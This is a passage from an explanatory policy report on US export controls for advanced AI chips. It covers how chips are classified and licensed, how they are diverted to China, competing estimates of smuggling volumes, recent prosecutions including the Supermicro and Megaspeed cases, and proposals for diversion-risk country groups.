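# Enforcing export controls on AI chips: diversion-risk country groups, chip registries and random inspections

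## How AI chips are controlled and how they are diverted

United States export controls bar companies from sending the most powerful AI chips to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It introduced them in October 2022, with China as the main target, and has rewritten them several times since.

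Many controlled chips still reach China. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a destination, user or use that the rules do not allow, usually after a lawful first sale. For example, a company in Southeast Asia lawfully buys servers, and some weeks later they are running in a Chinese data centre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the median estimate of computing power smuggled through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total. Proposed remedies include licence rules for countries where diversion is likely, a registry of who holds each chip and where, and random physical inspections. BIS has already adopted the country rule, requiring a licence since 19 November 2026 for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

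### Why the United States restricts the chips

The official reason for the controls is military. BIS argues in the preamble to its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help a state develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI.) According to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025), earlier BIS guidance, of 13 May 2025, described China as using such chips to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous weapons systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider effort to keep Chinese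 companies from the computing power that frontier models need, for civilian as well as military ends.

The controlled chips are ordinary commercial products. The same chip can rank videos for a social network or simulate a warhead, and an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which it is being used for. Enforcement therefore depends on knowing who owns a chip and where it is.

### What makes a chip controlled

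The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the body of rules that BIS administers, list sensitive goods under code numbers. AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised both entries and made total processing performance, or TPP, the main yardstick:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

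The 2 is there because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually count them that way already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, taking the highest result if the chip handles several number formats. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. (The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same.) The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, starts at 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. 3A090.a also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, which stops designers from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips instead of a large one.

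BIS also adds up TPP across chips. Under its November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre may supply Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP of computing power without a licence, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

### When a sale needs a licence

Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a part of the EAR, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations state a requirement. Whether they do depends mainly on four facts set out in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter classifies the item, and an honest mistake in classification does not remove the duty to obtain a licence. The exporter then checks whether that class of item needs a licence for that country, and whether an exception applies. Even if the destination does not trigger a licence requirement, the recipient or the intended use may.

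A German bank can buy a server with eight H200s for its own use in Frankfurt without a licence, because the server is a controlled item but Germany is not a destination that requires a licence for it. If the buyer in Frankfurt is a subsidiary of a company in Beijing, the seller needs a licence because of the user. If the buyer is a German cloud company that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, the seller needs a licence because of the use, provided the seller knows of the plan. If the server is going to Shanghai, the destination alone is enough to require a licence.

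Chips that require an export licence can still be exported if BIS grants one. BIS reviews some applications "case by case", on their merits, and others under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means that the applicant should expect a refusal.

### Re-exports and in-country transfers

The EAR cover US-origin items anywhere in the world, as well as some foreign-made items that are the direct product of US technology or software. Without the direct-product provision, the controls would miss much of the trade, since factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept its worldwide scope for advanced computing items.

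Later movements of the chip therefore raise the same four questions as the first sale. BIS's *Reexport*, a section of the EAR, covers shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* covers a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country. If a Thai company sells its servers to the Bangkok office of a Chinese firm, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs an American licence, even though neither party is American and the servers stay in Thailand.

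BIS struggles to enforce its controls on chips resold abroad. Exporters file declarations with US customs when goods leave the United States, but a shipment from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong requires no such filing, and a sale within Bangkok doesn't pass through any country's customs. Owners also generally don't have to tell BIS about resales that need no licence, so the agency has no running list that would help it spot unlawful ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes draft text for a notification requirement that would close this gap. BIS also depends on foreign governments whose own laws may not prohibit the resale. For example, WorldECR reports that Singapore used a fraud charge against three men in a 2025 case linked to Nvidia chips.

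Renting computing power is a separate matter because the chip does not move. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the position that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR dates back to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion. A Chinese company that was denied a shipment of chips could therefore use the same chip model in a foreign data centre. BIS narrowed this option in November 2026 by controlling large volumes of remote access. The rule also makes claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

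### Policy towards China in 2026

China can now buy some controlled chips lawfully. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if they go directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200 with a TPP of about 36,000, do not. The exporter must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that China will receive in total no more than half as many units of the product as US customers have. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Re-exports from third countries still face the presumption of denial,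 so a Malaysian company with spare H200s cannot use the case-by-case review to sell them to China, even though Nvidia might obtain a licence to sell the same model to the same customer.

Few chips have moved through this channel so far. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China also requires import approval, and the first limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US has approved far more chips than this, with records released by a House committee, covering December 2025 to May 2026, showing more than 879,000 AI chips in entries marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000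 AI Chips for China*). Buyers who want Blackwell chips, or who cannot get both governments' consent for H200s, still have a reason to turn to smugglers.

Chinese companies outside China face a stricter rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that a sale needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in country group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, wherever the buyer itself is located. The requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, moved it to another part of the EAR. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the plan, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and the guidance confirms that it had not. Lawyers quoted in *What does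 Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) regard the document as more a clarification than a new curb, though Beijing criticised it. Sellers have to find out who owns a buyer as well as where it is located.

### The path of a diverted server

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study by Harithas for the think tank CSIS, divides smuggling into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port and transshipment. Harithas identifies eleven tactics across these stages and argues that smuggling is probably more common than officials suspect, partly because the tactics are harder to catch when combined. His scheme best fits cargo that leaves port under false papers. But a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Southeast Asia may travel under correct papers and become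 contraband only when the buyer ships it on.

The chip designer knows what the chip can do and which server maker bought it. It must classify the chip correctly and is responsible for its own exports. The server maker, which mounts the chips and sells the finished machine, knows which distributor ordered it and perhaps the name of an end user. Neither company can directly see much of what happens after delivery.

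The distributor is better placed because it deals with the supposed end user. BIS wrote much of its May 2025 guidance for such sellers. The guidance lists eleven red flags, including customers who began ordering advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls, customers who order commercial quantities to a residential address, and companies with almost no online presence. If a buyer claims to run a data centre, BIS recommends that the seller obtain a written statement about the centre's infrastructure and visit the site. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises sellers to check that the site has enough power, cooling and floor space for the number of chips ordered. Ignoring warning signs gives a distributor no legal protection, since exporters "may not self-blind".

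The front company comes next, and it does know where the server is going. It poses as an end user. In one federal indictment that Morrison Foerster summarises, the front was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip trade. Prosecutors allege that its operators wrote fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. As that case shows, the front need not be in the third country. It commits the central offence when it exports or re-exports the server without a licence. Its owners can easily abandon it, because a company that exists for a few orders has little to lose, and if it is abroad they may be out of reach of an American court.

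A freight forwarder knows where it collected and delivered the boxes, but it may not know what is in them. Court papers from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, describe warehouse workers who replaced the manufacturer's labels with an invented brand and declared the goods as "adapters". Other schemes name a forwarder as the final customer to hide the real one. Prosecutors say that ALX Solutions, a Californian firm, did this with forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Banks can see where the money came from, which in all three cases was China or Hong Kong, although the goods were supposedly bound for customers elsewhere.

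The final buyer knows it has the server and very likely knows that nobody obtained a licence for it. C4ADS (2026), which maps active smuggling routes, lists university purchases among the ways that restricted chips enter China. The buyer is legally as liable as anyone, because the last of the EAR's ten general prohibitions forbids any person to buy, use, sell, finance, store, transport or forward an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. But a buyer in China has less to fear from an American prosecutor than from losing future supplies.

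An exporter that ships without a required licence breaks the rules whatever it believed. BIS can pursue the violation as a civil matter, while the Justice Department brings criminal cases over knowing or wilful conduct. But if a front company has no Chinese parent and operates in a country for which no licence is needed, the sale to it is lawful on its face. The distributor is then liable only if someone can prove that it knew, or chose not to know, that the chips would be diverted. The front company therefore protects sellers as well as hiding the final buyers. A licence requirement for the country itself removes some of that protection, because the seller must submit the transaction to BIS in advance.

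To tighten controls on the early part of the route, Harithas proposes that the government certify distributors and approve logistics firms, which would have to report any consignment that did not arrive on time so that BIS could make a spot check. These measures would help against the diversion of servers in transit, but would do much less about servers that are delivered, installed and then moved elsewhere, say a month later.

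To catch that server, BIS would need three pieces of information that the present system does not reliably supply. A diversion-risk country group would identify which lawful destinations deserve close scrutiny before a sale. A chip registry would record who holds the chip now, even if it has changed hands several times since the distributor sold it. An owner who has sold a server to China can still report it as present in Johor, so remote location verification or an on-site inspection would be needed to establish whether the chip is really there.

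## How many chips are diverted, and how anyone knows

Nobody counts diverted chips, so every published figure is an extrapolation from court papers, interviews with brokers, online advertisements, and differences between the number of servers a company imported and the number visitors could find. The most recent detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were diverted through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Based on Epoch's figure for the chips that China bought lawfully or made itself, diverted chips would provide about a fifth of the country's AI computing power at the low end of that range and more than half at the high end.

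CNAS explains why better data is scarce. Sellers have little legal incentive to learn where their chips end up, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating inside China. Researchers could trace American chips into Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware. Nobody in China has a similar reason to collect evidence, and anyone who looks for it there risks state retribution.

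### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In a June 2025 CNAS paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They presented four lines of evidence that large-scale smuggling exists and used part of that evidence to model the number of chips.

Two of the four are reasons to expect smuggling, but don't measure it. One is the precedent of chip shipments from China to Russia, which rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022 despite sanctions. The other is the incentive to get faster chips. By one estimate, the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best chip China could lawfully import, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip. Of 22 notable AI models developed only in China by 2025, just two were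 trained on Chinese chips. But not all of the other 20 are evidence of smuggling. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could lawfully import until October 2023.

The third line is journalism. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million and another order worth $103 million. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cites interviews by *The Information* with members of eight separate networks, each of which gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers may exaggerate to attract customers, but reporters also reviewed contracts and procurement documents. Prices offer a further clue. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than lawful ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that supply was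 plentiful. (Epoch AI allows for resale prices 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.)

For the fourth line, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips: 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one site said how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. The authors say this implies a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, which is what the averages give when applied to every listing:

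(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400

This count, based on public listings, is the weakest of the numbers, and the paper calls its data patchy and probably unreliable. Some sellers have no chips or sell counterfeits, some run several storefronts, and two brokers may advertise the same shipment, all of which would inflate the count. But the largest buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers, and the listings would miss those sales. The paper therefore treats the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

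Their model has two smuggling routes. In the first, small front companies buy from resellers abroad and supply vendors in China:

chips smuggled = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per year

The estimated number of vendors ranges from 38 to 150, centred on the roughly 70 that *The Wall Street Journal* found advertising openly in July 2024. Estimated sales per vendor range from 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,570 chips each, gives some 118,000 chips a year, which is not far from the published median. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, because the top of that range is almost sixty times the bottom. Press reports gave an average of only about 200 chips per vendor a year, and at that rate 70 vendors would sell just 14,000. The estimate therefore depends on a minority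 of very large sellers, and the evidence for them is a few reported orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

In the second route, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. In the model, one to ten such companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale in 2024, a 20% chance that they used both, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. They also warn that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties.

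In October 2023, the same authors put a 50% chance on more than 12,500 chips reaching China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median is eleven times as high. Nobody has measured the 2024 figure, so the comparison is between two models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling at the time as happening to a limited extent, and Allen knows of no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. But eight deals of $100 million each would come to 16,000 H100s at $50,000 a chip, the price in the 2,400-chip order, so if the smugglers told *The Information* the truth, the old midpoint of 12,500 was too low.

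CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For inference, which means running finished models, the range is 1% to 30% and the median is 6%. The inference share is lower because CNAS assumes that Nvidia's H20, which China could then import legally, was much better suited to inference than the H100. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly a third covers all the computing power China had accumulated by the end of 2025 and is based on the chips' peak speeds, so the gap between the two estimates is not evidence that smuggling's share tripled in a year.

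### Estimates through 2025

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projects it through 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI made new estimates for both years. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
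| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, because a smuggled chip must both leave the legal supply chain and find a buyer in China. The first estimate starts with allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments and press reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total for errors and for chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of about 25%. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

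The detection rate matters more than any other input, and it is largely a guess. Epoch took guidance from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25% and 33% of cases respectively. It reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a smuggler once also exposes earlier shipments. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. If investigators had exposed 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million.

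The second count, which comes to 700,000, starts from the black market in China and adapts the CNAS vendor model. Epoch widens the range for 2025 to 20 to 200 vendors, because journalists published fewer counts that year, and allows for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington also restricted the H20. *The Financial Times* found that smugglers moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those three months, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). One reseller reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch then adds chips that buyers import without a broker, which it estimates at around a fifth of the total.

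Epoch gives the diversion count more weight, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale count because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them raises the median.

ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. For 2025, Epoch's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure in H100-equivalents is 54% higher, because Epoch assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. One of these, the B200, counts as more than two H100s. *The Financial Times* described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market, so the assumption is reasonable.

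The three estimates share methods and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk builds on CNAS, Epoch uses the CNAS vendor model for half of its own, and all three draw on many of the same news stories. Epoch's list of diversion cases is the main independent check. All three count only hardware that physically enters China, so they exclude servers that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

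Epoch does not extend its estimate into 2026 and thinks it is unclear whether smuggling is rising or falling. The US restriction on H20 chips drove part of the growth in smuggling in 2025, and investigators have since broken up several large operations. But China's own limits on H20 imports may have revived demand for smuggled chips after the US lifted its restriction in July 2025.

### The prosecutions

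Federal prosecutors have made three notable cases public since November 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the smallest. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the next largest, Operation Gatekeeper. By far the largest case involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the main account of it is the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Fortune (2026) identifies the chips in that case as H200s and B200s.

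| | Janford Realtor | Operation Gatekeeper | Supermicro servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten computers with H100s stopped | H100s and H200s | Servers with H200s and B200s |
| Value | $3.89 million in payments from China | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 |
| Route | United States to China via Malaysia and Thailand | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Often United States to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, then China |
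| Front company | Janford Realtor, Florida | Hao Global, Texas, among other intermediaries | An unnamed Southeast Asian company |
| First public | November 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| Status | Charges against four people | Guilty pleas by Hao Global and its owner; charges against two others | One guilty plea; one not-guilty plea; one fugitive; a further defendant added in December 2026 |

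The Justice Department has not said in these announcements what first drew its attention to any of the three cases. Officers stopped two of Janford's four shipments, and federal authorities had detained some of the Gatekeeper goods before the arrests. In the Supermicro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before it became public, according to Epoch AI. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China.

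In Operation Gatekeeper, the money was easier to trace than the hardware. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In one purchase, according to court papers that The Wire China examined, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

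The Supermicro case has progressed the most since charges were filed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker, agreed on 12 November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts and to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the former head of Supermicro's Taiwan office, remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In a separate case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

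Some other defendants have already been sentenced. In June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

The dollar values in these cases include hardware that may not have reached China. The $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company bought, and prosecutors specify only $510 million of diversion, from late April to mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper includes exports that failed. Epoch counts 1,776 chips from that case as having reached China, which would be worth about $41 million at the price of the Lenovo order.

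Even so, the prosecutions as a whole very probably undercount diversion. They cover only schemes that somebody noticed, and front companies abroad may be beyond the reach of American courts. Gathering evidence strong enough for court also takes time. Prosecutors announced charges over the spring 2025 Supermicro shipments in March 2026. A rise in cases during 2026 is therefore evidence about smuggling in 2024 and 2025, and it reflects investigators' effort as well as the size of the trade.

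### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is the second-largest entry on Epoch's list after the Supermicro case. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch records the missing 50,000 chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents, since most seem to be Blackwells. The gap does not prove diversion, because Nvidia's count could have missed chips that were still in boxes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that data centres often keep new computers boxed for weeks or months. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

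The Commerce Department opened an investigation of possible diversion in 2024, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents visited a site in Singapore with local police, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation that was still open in early December 2026. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

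In May 2025, the month of the records request, Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Nvidia kept to that position for more than a year. The company also argued that smuggling would burden its business and that its partners had to follow the export rules.

Huang reversed himself before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said, according to MPR News' *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also testified that he first learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, well before his public denial. An investigation is not proof, but Huang left out a good reason for doubt when he said there was no evidence.

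Huang conceded much less about Nvidia's own role. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the diversion "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. Nvidia's admission settles whether diversion happens, which few outside the company still doubted, but does not help resolve the dispute over its scale.

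Five days later prosecutors tied Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They charged Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese national, and allege that he used his own companies to hide that the server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) also describes Shao as allegedly acting for Megaspeed. The new indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang, but not Megaspeed.

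The allegation also matters for the estimates. Epoch treated the two cases as separate because reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another supplier, Aivres. The two cases together make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list. If Megaspeed's import figures already include some of the Supermicro servers, Epoch has counted those servers twice and its diversion estimate is too high. The resale estimate would not change, because it relies on vendors and brokers inside China.

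## Sorting countries by the risk of diversion

Many of the known smuggling routes run through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan, which are all on good terms with the United States. For most of the time these schemes ran, sellers needed no licence to ship AI chips to ordinary buyers in any of the four. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) group countries mainly by the danger they pose themselves, and much less by the risk that goods will be diverted through them. A diversion-risk country group would let the EAR classify countries by that risk too.

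### Country groups in the existing rules

A country group is a list of countries in a supplement to Part 740 of the EAR. Being on a list matters only when another provision refers to that list, for example by requiring a licence to export a certain chip to any country in group D:1. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, exporters use the groups mainly to find out whether a licence exception is available, and only secondarily to identify countries of particular concern.

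BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* uses four country groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A covers members of the international export-control regimes, with one column each for conventional arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. Two more columns, A:5 and A:6, list partners that can receive many goods under a licence exception. Group B lists some 170 countries that qualify for routine exceptions, such as the one for low-value shipments, and is broad enough to include both Switzerland and Afghanistan. Group D covers countries of concern, with columns for national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which the United States embargoes or regards as supporters of terrorism.

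In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls from China to the countries in groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), except those also in A:5 or A:6. A sale to Saudi Arabia then needed a licence because the country is in D:4, and a sale to Vietnam because it is in D:1. BIS takes D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, which prevails if the two differ. None of these groups measures how likely goods are to be re-exported. Malaysia is not in group D, regardless of how many servers pass through it, because Washington has no arms embargo on it and does not list it as a missile concern.

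BIS has loosened its classification of the United Arab Emirates despite the country's record of diversion. The Wisconsin Project, a non-profit that campaigns against the spread of weapons, described more than two decades of diversion through the UAE in a 2007 letter to BIS, *Comments on the U.S. Commerce Department's Proposed Country Group C*. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network had sent most of its goods through the country. On 10 July 2026 BIS announced that it would remove the UAE from D:3 and D:4, and the country now appears in group A. The UAE's controls may well have improved since 2007, but the reasons BIS gave were the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American military operations.

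Officials consider diversion when they review individual licence applications. For goods controlled on national security grounds, BIS (2007) set a policy of approving sales to countries outside D:1 unless there was a significant risk of diversion to a D:1 country. But BIS does not review sales that need no licence, because the seller files no application.

### The proposal for a new kind of group

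BIS considered a country group based on diversion risk long before it controlled AI chips. In February 2007 it published *Country Group C* (2007), which asked for comments on a proposed list of "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The notice covered all goods under the EAR and proposed five criteria: how much trade passes through the country, whether its export and re-export controls are adequate, whether it has shown it cannot control diversion, whether its government is uninvolved in the diversion, and whether that government is unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods. The fourth criterion excludes governments that smuggle goods themselves, which would presumably be grouped with the targets of the controls. BIS gave the public two weeks to comment. The Wisconsin Project endorsed the idea in principle, but BIS never filled the group, and the current supplement still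 marks group C as "Reserved".

CNAS (2024) revived the idea for AI chips in a comment to BIS dated 21 February 2024. It recommended new country groups that reflect the risk of chip diversion, along with a chip registry and random inspections. The comment was a think tank's advice in a public consultation and had no legal force.

Four months earlier, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) had been less supportive of country lists. It favoured measures that work in any location, because Russia, terrorists and criminals might also want the chips and could buy them anywhere. It still named nine countries that the United States should encourage to verify end users: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the UAE and Vietnam. Of these, only Vietnam and the UAE were then in a country group that triggered the chip licence requirement.

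### Choosing the countries

The most obvious criterion is past diversion cases. Malaysia and Thailand would easily qualify, and so would Singapore, where the 2025 fraud case involved servers worth $390 million. But the number of cases also depends on where investigators look and where courts can act. Applying the criterion consistently would also be awkward for BIS, because Taiwan would become a candidate after the Keelung indictments and the United States would count as a diversion route itself. The front companies in two of the three main American prosecutions were in Florida and Texas.

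The volume of goods passing through a country was first on BIS's list in 2007, but it is a poor guide to the risk of chip diversion. A hundred thousand chips fit into 12,500 eight-chip servers, which would add very little to the traffic of any large port. Ranking countries by total transshipment would make the Netherlands look risky because of the oil and containers that pass through Rotterdam.

To judge a country's re-export law, an assessor has to check more than whether it requires permits for onward sales. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for exports of high-performance American AI chips. But Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* points out that the legal power behind this rule depends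 on a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. It is therefore unclear how closely Malaysian officials will examine a sale to a Chinese technology company that wants to train a chatbot.

Good laws don't necessarily keep a country off the BIS list either. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Singapore's position as much stronger than Malaysia's or Thailand's, but BIS included all three in its November 2026 list.

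A government's cooperation with inspectors already affects American licensing, but for individual companies rather than whole countries. Since 2022, the United States has been able to tighten restrictions on foreign companies when their governments prevent end-use checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. An advantage of sorting countries by cooperation is that a government can improve its standing quickly. But cooperation is a weaker guide to how many chips leave a country, since even Singapore's help at the Megaspeed site may have come too late.

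If BIS also sorted countries by how easily someone can form a front company and hide its owners, the criterion would barely separate risky countries from safe ones, because registering a company is quick and cheap in Britain, Singapore and much of the United States.

The remaining criterion compares a country's chip imports with its data-centre capacity. Counting its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A country that has imported 100,000 of them should therefore have

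100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts

of data-centre capacity available to run them. If it has only 50 megawatts, it can run about 36,000 of the chips, and the other 64,000 are in storage or somewhere else. Even that is generous to the country, because banks and web hosts will be using some of the 50 megawatts.

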